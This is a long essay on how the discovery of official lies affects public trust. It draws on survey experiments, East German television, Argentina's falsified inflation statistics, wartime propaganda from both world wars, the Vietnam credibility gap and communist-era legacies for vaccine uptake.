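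A government normally knows its own plans for car registration, so a false denial is hard to excuse as a mistake unless the plan changed afterwards. Growth and pollution figures are estimates, and an honest office can get them wrong or use different monitoring stations. Under the reputation model, the false denial should therefore damage trust more than false figures do. The correction about the economy also gave readers a reason not to blame the central government, because the figures were falsified locally and the central government's own inspectors had denounced them. The survey then measured support for the central government.

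### East Germany in 1989

Both experiments showed people the truth directly. In East Germany in 1989, West German television broadcast the truth every evening, but only some households could receive it. Thousands of East Germans were leaving for the West that summer and autumn, many of them through Hungary. The official line was that West Germany was running a "malicious campaign of slander" and luring citizens away, according to a statement in the German Propaganda Archive at Calvin University.

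Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula studied how viewers reacted to state news that hid the extent of the crisis. According to their summary on the American Journal of Political Science's website, they combined 17,551 approval ratings of state media from weekly surveys with a daily record of what West German news programmes covered. That record showed when viewers could have learned what the state news was leaving out.

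Gläßel and Paula could separate the effect of discovery from general discontent because Western coverage varied from week to week and reception varied from place to place. When Western news gave a lot of time to the emigrants, viewers within range could see that state news had omitted the story, and viewers out of range could not. Shortages or anger at the leadership would affect both areas, so a fall in approval of state news concentrated among people who could watch the Western reports would point to the exposed omission. They found this pattern, with strong disapproval of the censorship among viewers who had access to Western television.

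The data's catalogue entry, *Replication data for: Sometimes less is more* (2019), records that a research institute at the University of North Carolina reproduced the article's tables and figures. This rules out errors of calculation, but respondents may still have answered insincerely. The bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, warns that East German audience research was open to manipulation and that its figures need caution. Because the method compares changes in approval between areas, a constant distortion would do little harm, but one that changed during the autumn would be more serious. Western news also showed the regime in trouble, which may have made viewers who could receive it more willing to give a bad rating that they had long thought deserved.

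In a 1984 survey of people who had left East Germany, which the bpb also reports, 85% had watched Western news and only 14% had watched *Aktuelle Kamera*, the state's news programme. Emigrants were not typical, but if many viewers had long discounted state news, it is puzzling that it still had credibility to lose. One possible explanation is that people tolerate familiar slanting until it conceals something that matters to them, in this case the departure of friends and colleagues. Gläßel and Paula also cite laboratory experiments from the 1970s in which people who found that they were being censored reacted with strong rejection and distrusted the censors, a stronger response than calmly revising their beliefs.

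The ruling party came to a similar view once it had lost control. According to the record of its extraordinary congress of December 1989, reproduced on gvoon, the gap between the media and daily life produced scepticism, then growing anger, and finally fierce outrage. The record blames Joachim Herrmann, who met the party leader, Erich Honecker, every day to hear what he wanted in the main newspaper and the television news. Delegates had an interest in blaming two men who had fallen from power, but viewers already knew that the party controlled the news.

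Approval of television news is not the same as loyalty to the state. Gläßel and Paula argue that the exposed censorship fuelled outrage in the weeks before the revolution, and their ratings support this. The ratings do not show how much the outrage contributed to the regime's fall, which had many other causes.

### The conditions for a costly discovery

These cases suggest that a false official message damages trust most when people learn the truth from a source the government does not control, care about the subject, and know who is responsible. Argentina met all three conditions from 2007 to 2015, and economists measured how people responded.

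In early 2007, with inflation above 10%, the Argentine government removed senior staff at the national statistics institute, including Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the team that calculated consumer prices. Official monthly inflation dropped from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February, and employees told the public what had happened. Independent estimates of annual inflation soon averaged about 10 percentage points above the official rate. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) shows that households' inflation expectations quickly diverged from the official figures and followed the unofficial ones.

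In December 2012 they also surveyed 3,138 people online. Most participants read that annual inflation was about 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial source, and then estimated inflation over the past year themselves. All six messages were based on real indicators. A control group that read no figure estimated 28.3% on average.

| Inflation rate in the message | Average estimate after an official source | Average estimate after an unofficial source |
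|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

People treated an official figure of 10% much like an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% much like an unofficial 30%. They had learned roughly how large the lie was and corrected for it. The official 10%, which was close to the government's headline rate, left people's estimates almost unchanged, but an official 30% raised them by nearly 14 points. The reputation model predicts this response when people expect a government to hide bad news.

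The sample was richer and better educated than the country, and only 24% had voted for the president, Cristina Kirchner, so it probably discounted official figures more than the average Argentine did. Earlier work by Cavallo and colleagues also found that only about half of people's reaction to figures in such surveys was genuine. However, the national data are consistent with the survey's findings. When unofficial inflation fell by five points between December 2012 and July 2013, expectations rose by one point, so the government gained nothing from a real improvement.

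The Argentine government did not lose office over the false figures, at least not quickly. Kirchner won the 2011 election with 54% of the vote, more than four years after the manipulation began. Voters had other reasons for their choice, and some may have cared more about their jobs or pensions than about a false price index. The case fits the distinction between a government's credibility and its support, with far more at stake than in a two-minute survey.

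People in Argentina needed an outside source to show that official inflation figures were false, and the government knew this. In 2011 it fined private consultants 500,000 pesos for refusing to hand over their methods, after which opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, published an average of private estimates. These estimates were hard to dismiss because several indices built from different data gave similar results. The form of the evidence also matters. Mark Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* summarises experiments with over 15,000 Americans in which politicians called a true scandal fake. The tactic helped them with voters of different parties, but less when there was video of the wrongdoing.

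Outside evidence has little effect if nobody uses it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Can Reduce Misinformation When Public Scrutiny is High*, compared the reported output of 296 Chinese cities with satellite measurements of their lights at night, and estimated that local governments overstated output by 2.3 points on average. In cities where residents often sued the authorities or commented on government message boards, the overstatement shrank by about half a point after the city began to publish announcements on the messaging service WeChat. Where residents seldom did so, it tended to grow. This suggests that officials expect to suffer if they are caught when the public is checking, although they may fear their superiors, who decide on promotions, more than their citizens.

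People check official figures when the subject matters to them. With inflation between 15% and 30%, and no legal way to link contracts to prices, Argentine households had to estimate inflation themselves whenever they agreed a rent or a wage. A false figure could cost them money that month. Few people make any decision that depends on whether the economy grew by 6.7%. The air-pollution result shows that a false figure on an important subject does not always reduce support. Beijing's residents care about their air, yet support held up there too. Nobody can feel the difference between 86 and 99 micrograms, and the gap did not change what anyone should do.

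It was clear who was responsible in Argentina, where the government had publicly replaced the statisticians, and in East Germany, where the government controlled the broadcaster. It was less clear in Xiang and Neo's economy scenario, where a reader could blame provincial officials. This condition has the weakest support, since none of these experiments varied who told a falsehood while keeping everything else the same. Gläßel and Paula also point out that careful journalists hold back stories they cannot confirm, so an audience that has learned to suspect censorship may wrongly take them for censors and trust them less.

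A government can also lose trust without having lied. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 328 adults in Britain imagined a public health official announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. The official confirmed to half of them that it was 60% effective, and told the others that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust in the official fell in both groups, but it ended a modest 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who had heard the confident version.

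Before the contradiction, the two groups had trusted the official equally, so admitting uncertainty had not lowered trust. Batteux and colleagues had expected that it would. In an earlier study by other researchers, also about a vaccine in an imagined pandemic, vaguer wording ("we are not sure exactly how effective it will be") did lower trust. The official in Batteux's study may have avoided this by giving a range and a reason for it.

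## War propaganda and the disbelief that followed it

Experiments like these follow people for a few weeks at most. Only history can show whether citizens hold a falsehood against their government for decades, and wars provide some of the best-documented cases. Governments at war have strong reasons to mislead their citizens, and much of what they hide comes out after the war. But wars also kill people, raise prices and sometimes end in defeat, and any of these can turn citizens against even a government that told them the truth. Historians therefore know a good deal about the official falsehoods of the two world wars and Vietnam, but much less about how far those falsehoods reduced trust.

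### Atrocity stories in the First World War

Reports that German soldiers were killing Belgian civilians reached Britain within weeks of the invasion of August 1914. The government appointed a committee under Lord Bryce, a former ambassador to the United States. In 1915 the committee found German forces guilty of widespread atrocities. British newspapers also printed wilder stories, of soldiers cutting off Belgian children's hands and, in 1917, of a German factory that boiled down corpses for fat.

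Within days of the United States entering the war in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson set up the Committee on Public Information, led by the journalist George Creel, to win support for the war. The committee issued pamphlets, posters and news releases, and recruited about 75,000 volunteers, called Four Minute Men, to give short patriotic speeches in cinemas while the projectionist changed reels. One of its magazine advertisements told readers to report anyone who spread pessimistic stories to the Justice Department. Most of the campaign was open, although people listening to a neighbour in a cinema may not have realised that the government had supplied the talking points.

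Much of the exposure came from people who had produced the propaganda. In 1920 Creel published *How We Advertised America*, a proud account of the committee's methods that also showed readers how deliberately their government had set out to shape their opinions. In 1925 the British Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that he accepted Germany's denial of the corpse-factory story. In 1928 Arthur Ponsonby, a Labour member of Parliament who hoped to prevent another war, collected the discredited stories in *Falsehood in War-Time*.

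Ponsonby's book was misleading. As the historian Stephen Badsey notes in *The British Propaganda Effort 1914-1919*, Ponsonby blamed deliberate government propaganda for almost every wartime tall story he could find. Badsey also regards the power of British propaganda as largely a myth, which some propagandists encouraged by boasting about their influence. Some of the atrocities were real, too. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer later established that German troops killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914, although the severed hands were a legend. British and American readers in the 1920s therefore came to believe in a larger deception than their governments had carried out. In the reputation model, people react to the lie they think they have found, so an exaggerated exposure makes a government lose more credibility than it deserves to.

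By the 1930s many Americans feared that British propaganda had drawn their country into the First World War and might draw it into another. Badsey counts this fear among the causes of the Neutrality Acts, which from 1935 restricted American dealings with countries at war. In September 1939, soon after the Second World War began, the polling company Gallup found that 30% of Americans had no confidence in news from England and France, and only 8% had complete confidence in it. For news from Germany, the figures were 66% and 1%.

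The same poll shows that Americans believed some of what the British said. A German submarine had just sunk the *Athenia*, a British passenger ship, and the German press suggested that Britain had sunk it to stir up feeling against Germany. Sixty per cent of Americans held Germany responsible, 9% did not, and the rest were unsure. The poll can't show how much of the doubt dated from 1914–18, because nobody had asked the question before then, and sensible people discount news from any country at war.

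### Disbelief in reports of the Holocaust

The doubt mattered most when the reports were true. On 17 December 1942 the Allied governments, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, issued a joint declaration citing numerous reports that Germany had gone from persecuting Jews to exterminating them, according to the National WWII Museum's *‘Cold-Blooded Extermination’*. The German propaganda ministry banned the declaration at home. Abroad it called the text "typical British-Jewish atrocity propaganda", according to *Nazis Fearing Effect of Allied Declaration Report Anglo-American Atrocities*, a report from the time by the Jewish news agency JTA. The exposures of the 1920s had made it easier for the ministry to dismiss the reports this way.

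The declaration left many Americans unconvinced. In early 1943 Gallup asked whether the reported killing of two million Jews was true or just a rumour. Of those polled, 47% thought it true, 29% thought it a rumour, and 24% had no opinion (Jewish Virtual Library, *U.S. Policy During WWII*). By late 1944 most people accepted the accounts of mass murder but guessed far too few victims (Gallup, 1944, *Three In Every Four In U. S. Think Nazi Cruelty Stories True*). Germany and its collaborators had by then murdered more than five million Jews, but only just under a quarter of respondents believed that the Germans had murdered more than a million people in concentration camps, and 36% put the number at 100,000 or fewer (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2019, *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust*).

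Janda (2013), *A Comparative and Analytical Study of News Reportage of the Holocaust*, a thesis on the London *Times* and the *New York Times*, gives the memory of earlier atrocity stories as one reason editors were cautious. Janda also draws on the historian Peter Novick's account of the US Office of War Information and the British Ministry of Information, which ran the two governments' wartime publicity. Officials in both agencies concluded that the facts appeared to be confirmed, but that the public would think them exaggerated and publishing them would damage the agencies' credibility. A survey of citizens would miss this effect of distrust, because it consists of true statements that governments withheld or played down.

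Some senior officials, including Britain's coordinator of intelligence, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, still doubted the reports in August 1943, according to Jewish Virtual Library. Cavendish-Bentinck wrote that month that the accounts of gas chambers reminded him of the corpse-factory story, which in his view had led people to brush aside true reports of German crimes. This is strong evidence that the old falsehood influenced him, even though he recognised that it had made others too sceptical.

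But the disbelief had other causes, and antisemitism was a large one. In April 1938, 54% of Americans told Gallup that the persecution of Jews in Europe was partly the Jews' own fault, and 11% said it was entirely their fault. That November, after mobs in Germany had attacked Jews and their property across the country, 94% of Americans disapproved of the Nazis' treatment of Jews, but 71% opposed letting more Jewish exiles into the United States. According to PBS's *Disbelief of Atrocities*, some isolationists and antisemites thought European Jews were inventing horrors to lure America into the war. In 1942, Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress's representative in Geneva, sent a telegram warning of a plan to murder all the Jews of Europe. The organisation wanted firm facts before circulating it, and its leaders feared that editors would take it for Jewish propaganda. They feared prejudice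 against the source, which could have existed without any government lies about Belgium.

The Holocaust was also hard to imagine. In 1943 Jan Karski, a Polish courier who had secretly entered the Warsaw ghetto, described what he had seen to Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the US Supreme Court. Frankfurter said he did not believe him, then explained that he was not accusing Karski of lying but found the account too horrible to believe. According to PBS, some people at the time also objected that a practical nation would not kill skilled workers in the middle of a war. A writer in The Spectator (1942) noticed a "spontaneous reaction" against atrocity stories and attributed it as much to healthy incredulity as to a wish to be spared pain.

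The way newspapers presented the news probably made it easier to doubt. The historian Laurel Leff counted 1,186 stories in the *New York Times* about what was happening to Europe's Jews, 26 of them on the front page. Janda disputes Leff's claim that the paper buried the subject, pointing out that war news crowded out much else and that paper rationing held the London *Times* to eight to ten pages. Arthur Hays Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, also did not want readers to regard it as a Jewish newspaper. Whatever the reasons, readers who read about mass murder in a short item on an inside page could reasonably conclude that the editors were not sure of it.

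The polls can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked people why they doubted the reports. Someone who guessed 100,000 deaths might have been unable to picture a larger number, or might have remembered the corpse factory story and cut the official figure accordingly, much as Argentine households later adjusted official inflation. The memory of the First World War seems to have influenced editors and officials, some of whom cited it at the time. Its effect on the wider public is plausible but unmeasured, and people who disliked Jews or could not take in the scale of the killing could have doubted the reports without it. Many readers accepted the full truth only in the spring of 1945, when they saw newsreels and photographs from the liberated camps. AI-made images may make that kind of proof easier to deny.

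### Japan's Imperial General Headquarters

Japan set up an Imperial General Headquarters in November 1937, four months after invading China, to direct its army and navy together. Each service had a press department there, and their announcements became known as *daihon'ei happyō*. Aizawa's *大本営発表とミッドウェー海戦*, a study of the announcements and the Battle of Midway for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, counts 846 of them during the Pacific war and finds those from the first six months broadly accurate. After Pearl Harbor, the navy at first reported damage to only the six American battleships it had confirmed hitting, although it had hit all eight. It also withdrew a claim to have sunk an aircraft carrier. Errors of one or two ships remained, and by June 1942 the announcements implied that four American carriers had sunk when only one had.

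Japan's navy began deliberately lying to the public around the Battle of Midway in June 1942, in which it lost four carriers. Its press department wanted to announce two sunk and two damaged, arguing that the public should know about the defeat and would rally in response. The operations staff, who feared for morale, insisted on one sunk and one badly damaged. The announcement also claimed that the navy had sunk two American carriers instead of one, which made the defeat look like a slight victory.

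The gap then grew enormously. *Information We Can Trust?*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, compares the ships announced as sunk during the war with the real losses:

| Ships lost in the war | Announced | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Allied battleships | 43 | 4 |
| Allied aircraft carriers | 84 | 11 |
| Japanese battleships | 3 | 8 |
| Japanese aircraft carriers | 4 | 19 |

The wording was misleading too. Headquarters called a retreat *tenshin*, "changing course in order to advance", and described the destruction of a unit as a jewel shattering. The article attributes the inflated claims against the enemy partly to self-deception. Headquarters relied on pilots' reports, which became less accurate as experienced pilots died, and officers under pressure to deliver victories exaggerated further. The army and navy also had to approve the announcements, and when someone wanted to admit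 a defeat, a colleague would warn about morale. Newspapers no longer checked the announcements.

In the worst case, false claims misled the state as well as its citizens. In October 1944 Headquarters announced that Japanese aircraft had sunk or damaged 19 American carriers off Formosa, now Taiwan. According to Aizawa, the American force had only 17, two of which were lightly damaged. Navy officers soon realised that the claim was wrong, but they published no correction and did not tell the army. The army changed its plan for defending the Philippines because of the supposed victory and suffered a serious defeat.

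Soldiers' letters and returning servicemen contradicted the official reports, as did the approach of the fighting and, from late 1944, American bombers over Japanese cities. More than eight million people then left the cities and told others about the raids. Late in 1945 American investigators and interviewers of Japanese ancestry questioned about 3,150 civilians, and the results appear in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947). Asked what they had thought of wartime reports of the air raids, 40% said that they had not believed them, 27% that they had, and 9% that they had believed them at first. The rest gave no answer, did not know or had not followed the news. *Information We Can Trust?* therefore goes too far in claiming that by the end of the war the public no longer believed anything from Headquarters.

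Whether people in Japan believed official claims depended largely on whether they could check them. Until July 1944, while the fighting was still on distant islands that few Japanese knew, only about a tenth of the population doubted that Japan would win. By the end of the year, after the loss of Saipan and the first large air raids, about a third did. Propaganda about the brutality of Americans, whom hardly anybody in Japan had met, worked much better. About half of those interviewed admitted they had hated and feared Americans during the war, and many changed their minds only when they saw how the occupying troops behaved.

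Some respondents may have claimed a scepticism they had not felt, since the interviewers worked for the army that had just won the war and everybody by then knew the truth about the announcements. But some evidence predates the surrender. In April 1945 reporters for Domei, the national news agency, wrote that people, even elementary school pupils, read "some" damage as considerable and "negligible" damage as heavy. Like the Argentines, they had learned what the official wording meant. In December 1944 an Australian listening post heard a Japanese radio announcer urge the government to tell people the truth, according to *More Truth Wanted* (1944), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*. It is unclear whether the announcer had permission.

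The United States meanwhile built the kind of credibility that Sobel describes. Its planes dropped leaflets naming cities that it intended to bomb, and then bombed several of them. Among Japanese who had come across these warnings, 61% believed them and 14% did not. The most common reason for believing them was that the raids had come as announced, and a Tokyo official told investigators that people then began to accept other American propaganda.

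*War and the latent public*, an article on how Japanese scholars and officials studied rumour, describes a 1938 report that Nishigaya Tōru, a Tokyo prosecutor, wrote for the Home Ministry. In the first year and a half of the war in China, the military police had processed 659 cases of rumour-mongering involving 789 people. One man came under investigation for calling the invasion stupid. Nishigaya argued that excessive control of the media would only create better conditions for rumours, and that enforcing the law too zealously would undermine trust in the state, making people less likely to believe the government when it tried to correct a rumour. He drew on the sociologist Shimizu Ikutarō, who had argued that people turn to rumour when their usual news stops, and use it to pass on opinions they dare not state as their own.

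Japanese police recorded many more rumours late in the war. The sociologist Ikeuchi Hajime, who preserved the police files, later took the increase as a sign of growing scepticism towards official media. But the police were also looking harder, so the rise may reflect officials' anxiety as much as the public's. The files still make it hard to accept the account that the American occupation authorities favoured after 1945, in which propaganda had completely fooled the Japanese people. That account offered ordinary citizens an excuse for supporting the war, and it would also have made the discovery of the truth look like a greater shock than it was.

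Aizawa explains that as the facts about the late-war announcements became widely known, *daihon'ei happyō* became another word for a lie, and it still is. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, critics applied it to claims by the economy ministry and the Tokyo Electric Power Company that nuclear power was safe. They used it again in 2021, three-quarters of a century after the surrender, for the government's assurances that Tokyo could hold the Olympics safely during the pandemic.

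The survival of a phrase is weak evidence of a lasting loss of trust. People in 2011 had fresh reasons to doubt assurances about nuclear safety, since reactors had melted down, and the phrase may have been the handiest insult. To show that the wartime announcements lowered trust in modern officials, a researcher would have to find Japanese people who were less trusting because they knew the history. The falsehoods also do not account for all the anger in 1945. Many people blamed their leaders for the air raids, the hunger and the defeat, and an honest government that had started and lost the same war would have faced much of that anger. Attachment to the Emperor remained strong even though Headquarters had issued its announcements in the name of his armed forces, so distrust of one official source had not spread to every part of the state.

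### Vietnam and the American credibility gap

From about 1965, American journalists wrote of a "credibility gap" between what President Lyndon Johnson's administration said about Vietnam and what reporters saw there. In August 1964 Johnson told the public that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress authorised him to use force. The second attack almost certainly never happened. As the war grew, officials announced steady progress, often measured by the number of enemy dead. In November 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, told an audience in Washington that the end was coming into view. Ten weeks later, in the Tet offensive, Communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities across South Vietnam.

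In June 1971 the *New York Times* began to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had ordered. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on it, leaked it to the newspaper. The papers showed that officials were planning to bomb North Vietnam in 1964 while President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning as the candidate who would avoid a wider war. President Richard Nixon's administration went to court to stop publication and lost. Because the evidence came from the government's own files, it was hard to dismiss as enemy slander.

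Trust in the government fell steeply over these years. Garrett Graff, a historian of Watergate, blames the war, the leaked papers and the Watergate scandal together for a loss of public faith that still troubles the country's leaders (Government Executive, 2026). His claim rests on one of the longest series in opinion research, which Bell (2025) compiles for the Pew Research Center in *Public Trust in Government*. Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans whether they trust the government in Washington to do what is right just about always or most of the time. In the first survey, 73% did. That was forty years after Creel's committee, so any distrust of the government as a whole that the First World War caused had evidently not lasted or had never been large.

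The surveys were far enough apart to compare each fall with what happened before it. The party columns include people who leaned towards each party.

| Year | Trust the government | Democrats | Republicans | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 77% | 80% | 73% | Gulf of Tonkin |
| 1966 | 65% | 71% | 54% | Combat troops sent to Vietnam; riots in American cities |
| 1968 | 62% | 66% | 60% | Tet; murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy |
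| 1970 | 54% | 52% | 61% | Nixon takes office; invasion of Cambodia |
| 1972 | 53% | 48% | 62% | Pentagon Papers; Watergate burglary |
| 1974 | 36% | 36% | 38% | Watergate exposed; Nixon resigns; oil crisis and inflation |
| 1980 | 25% | 31% | 23% | Second oil crisis and inflation; hostages in Iran |

Trust fell by 52 points between 1964 and 1980. Almost half of the fall, 24 points, came by 1972, while Vietnam dominated politics. The largest drop between two surveys, 17 points, coincided with Watergate and the first oil crisis. Trust fell another 11 points after American troops had left Vietnam.

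Trust was only one point lower in the survey that followed the Pentagon Papers than in the one before, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This weakens the case that discovery caused most of the loss of trust. One explanation is that trust had already fallen by 23 points and many Americans already believed that officials had misled them, so the documents confirmed old suspicions. The reputation model predicts a small effect in that case. The papers also ended in 1968 and exposed Johnson's administration more than Nixon's, so some readers may have blamed people who had already left office.

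Watergate complicates the argument in a different way. Burglars working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in June 1972, and Nixon lied about the cover-up until White House tapes proved it. The scandal shows that official lying can damage trust, but it is weak evidence about the cost of propaganda because the lies concealed a crime and were not meant to persuade the public about a policy. Between 1972 and 1974, trust fell by 24 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Republicans had more trust to lose because the president was from their party.

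Party loyalty explains part of the earlier decline too. Between 1968 and 1970, as Nixon replaced Johnson, trust fell by 14 points among Democrats and rose by one point among Republicans. Bell finds that since the 1970s supporters of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more than supporters of the other party have. The clearest sign that something besides party reduced trust is the fall among Democrats from 80% in 1964 to 66% in 1968, when a president of their own party was running the war. But even that drop includes the effects of riots, assassinations and the war itself.

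A war can lose public support without any deception. The political scientist John Mueller found in the early 1970s that, as American casualties mounted, support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell in much the same way, although Korea is not remembered for a credibility gap. Support for a war is different from trust in a government, but the comparison suggests that Johnson would have become unpopular even if he had been candid. It might have happened sooner, since honest reports would have shown the public how badly the war was going.

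The economy is the other main rival explanation. Inflation went above 10% in 1974 and again from 1979 to 1981, and people whose wages lag behind prices have good reason to doubt that the government is doing what is right. Bell lists the economic struggles of the 1970s alongside Vietnam and Watergate. Trust recovered to 44% by 1984, when inflation had come down, and rose again in the boom of the late 1990s, though Americans still remembered Vietnam. A memory that stays the same can't explain why trust rises and falls, although it could still have kept trust lower throughout than it would otherwise have been.

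The sharpest recovery came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2001, 31% of Americans trusted the government, and in early October Gallup found 60%. Trust then fell during the Iraq war, and it has not been above 31% since 2007. The government had justified the war with claims about weapons that turned out not to exist, so Iraq may be a second case of the same kind, with the 2008 financial crisis having a similar role to oil and inflation in the 1970s.

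Trust in the federal government stood at 17% in September 2025, one of the lowest figures ever recorded. Much of the recent change reflects who holds office. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll report, finds that trust in federal information has also fallen. The share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about inflation fell from 26% in 2024 to 18%, and about health care from 26% to 16%. These changes are too recent to be a delayed effect of the 1960s. Most Americans alive today were born after the last American troops left Vietnam, so if that war still lowers their trust, they must have learned the distrust from parents, teachers, books or films.

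## How long distrust lasts: communist and formerly communist countries

Polls show how Americans' trust has changed over time, but researchers cannot use them to compare people who heard the falsehoods about Vietnam with otherwise similar people who did not. Communist rule allows better comparisons because it began and ended at known dates and stopped at borders, one of which ran through Germany. Inside those borders, governments controlled the schools, newspapers and broadcasters for forty years or more, so if propaganda does lasting damage to trust, the damage should be easiest to find there. But the effect of propaganda is hard to isolate, because the people who received it also lived with secret police and shortages, and most of those in Europe then saw their economy collapse.

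### Comparing countries, regions and birth cohorts

Scholars call a lasting effect of a past regime a legacy. *Communist Legacies and Political Values and Behavior* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker, 2011) describes several ways to look for one. The broadest is to compare formerly communist countries with the rest of the world, adjust for differences such as income and education, and see whether a gap remains. That gap could still come from anything else that sets the region apart, including its history before communism. And if communism made a country poor and poverty made its people distrustful, adjusting for income removes part of the legacy from the comparison.

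Regions of one country have more in common than separate countries do. East and West Germans shared a language and, until 1945, a state, which makes it easier to attribute differences between them to their decades apart. But the two halves already differed before the division in religion, politics and how many women had jobs. Any comparison made since 1990 also reflects the upheaval that followed the end of communism, which the west largely escaped.

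Researchers can also compare birth cohorts, or people born in the same years. Older Poles lived under communism for longer than younger Poles, and researchers can use countries that were never communist to estimate how much older and younger people differ anyway. But for anybody born after the communists took power, the number of years lived under communism equals the person's age when it ended. A Pole born in 1950 was 39 when communism fell and had lived under it for 39 years, while one born in 1975 was 14 and had lived under it for 14 years. If the older Pole is less trusting today, the reason may be 25 more years of official newspapers, or having a trade and a family to support when the factories closed. Within a single country, researchers can separate these explanations only by studying people born before the communists took over, few of whom are still alive.

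### Trust in vaccines

Attitudes to vaccines are a good test of whether distrust spreads from one subject to another, because a government's lies about harvests or elections are not direct evidence of whether a measles vaccine works. In *The institutional origins of vaccines distrust*, Costa-Font, Garcia-Hombrados and Nicińska (2023) used a 2018 survey that asked adults in 122 countries whether vaccines were safe and effective. They left out Germany, because the data did not distinguish east from west, and countries such as China and Vietnam, whose communism they considered different from the Soviet kind. They compared people of different ages within each country, which cancels out anything that affects the whole country equally, such as a badly run health service.

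People who had ever lived under Soviet-style communism rated both the safety and the effectiveness of vaccines about 2% lower on a five-point scale. This small difference would turn an average of 4 into about 3.9, and the vast majority of people in the region still agreed that vaccines were safe and effective. Those who had lived under communism also had less trust in their neighbours and in medical advice from doctors and the government. Their loss of trust in the national government was twice as large as in their neighbours. Costa-Font and colleagues conclude that doubts about vaccines come from a wider distrust of the state, though they concede that this evidence is not conclusive.

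Communist governments had real successes in vaccination to advertise. Hungary's polio campaign became a model for the World Health Organization, and Czechoslovakia was among the first countries to eliminate the disease. Officials contrasted their polio-free countries with the struggling West. So people who came to doubt vaccines after 1989 had not discovered that these boasts were false, unlike patients whose own health authorities have deceived them. Their distrust may have spread from other subjects. They may also have resented how the state had vaccinated them, which was compulsory and organised in an almost military way. In that case, their doubt came from compulsion and has little to do with propaganda.

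### The vaccination gap in Germany

In the summer of 2021 Germans faced the kind of real choice that O'Neill prefers to survey answers as evidence of trust, because the Covid-19 vaccine was free, plentiful and voluntary. Berniell, Fawaz and colleagues (2021), in *The COVID-19 Curtain*, analysed interviews with 1,611 Germans over 55, of whom 92% had had a dose or booked one. They compared people born in the east with people born in the west:

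| Outcome | East minus west, in percentage points | The same, after adjusting for health, income, education and childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated against Covid-19 or booked | −7.7 | −5.8 |
| Vaccinated, booked or wanting the vaccine | −5.0 | −3.0 (could be chance) |
| Does not want the vaccine | +3.7 | +3.0 (borderline) |
| Had a flu vaccine in the past year | +12.0 | +13.2 |

The gap of about 8 points is large for a population in which nearly everybody accepted the vaccine. Part of it came from people delaying vaccination, because it narrows when those who still intended to get the vaccine are counted as willing. East Germans were also less careful about keeping their distance and covering coughs. The gap remained when Berniell and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that the pandemic had been milder in the east.

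The flu figures show the opposite pattern, which makes a general distrust of medicine an unlikely explanation. East Germany required vaccination against diphtheria, tuberculosis and smallpox and fined those who refused, so older easterners grew up treating ordinary vaccines as routine. The east fell behind on a new vaccine that the government was urging on people in a hurry, which required more trust than a familiar one.

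Berniell and colleagues suggest that lower social capital explains the gap. They measured it with an index combining voluntary work, political activity and trust in other people. Easterners scored about 0.25 points lower, and each extra point went with a chance of vaccination 2.2 percentage points higher. The difference in scores would therefore account for about half a percentage point, less than a tenth of the gap. An index built from three survey questions probably understates the effect, but most of the gap remains unexplained. The index also leaves out trust in government, which would be the most relevant measure.

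In the rest of Europe, the gap between people born in communist countries and others was far larger, at 22 points, or 13 after fuller adjustment. Emigrants from communist countries living in western Europe were also less likely than others there to have had the Covid-19 vaccine, although they had flu vaccines about as often. So at least some of the difference comes from the people themselves, not from how well their home countries ran their vaccination campaigns. But emigrants are an unusual group, and Berniell and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of communist rule from the effect of its fall.

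### China, where the regime did not fall

China's Communist Party stayed in power, so any lasting distrust there cannot come from the regime's collapse. In the spring of 1989, students in Beijing led almost two months of demonstrations for free speech and elections, until the army cleared Tiananmen Square by force on the night of 3 June. The authorities have discouraged discussion of these events ever since, and a survey company could not ask people whether they had taken part in the protests.

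*The Long-Term Impact of Mobilization and Repression on Political Trust* compares graduates who started college just before a major protest movement with those who started just after the government suppressed it. More than 25 years later, those who had been at college during the movement were significantly less likely to trust the government. The difference was largest for the central government and smallest for local government.

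Comparing the two groups directly could mislead, because students who start college late differ from those who start on time. The researchers therefore used the September cut-off that normally determines when Chinese children start school. Somebody born in late August 1970 would usually have reached college in autumn 1988, and somebody born a few days later in autumn 1989. Which side of the cut-off a birthday falls on is close to random. Some people did not keep to this timetable because they failed the entrance exam and tried again, so the researchers used only the part of the difference in exposure that the cut-off predicts, a method called fuzzy regression discontinuity.

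Fear probably did not create this result. If graduates who had seen the crackdown were more cautious with interviewers, they would have hidden more of their distrust, and the true difference would be larger than the measured one. The pattern across levels of government also looks like blame directed at the national leadership, which sent in the army, and this is some evidence against a general spillover.

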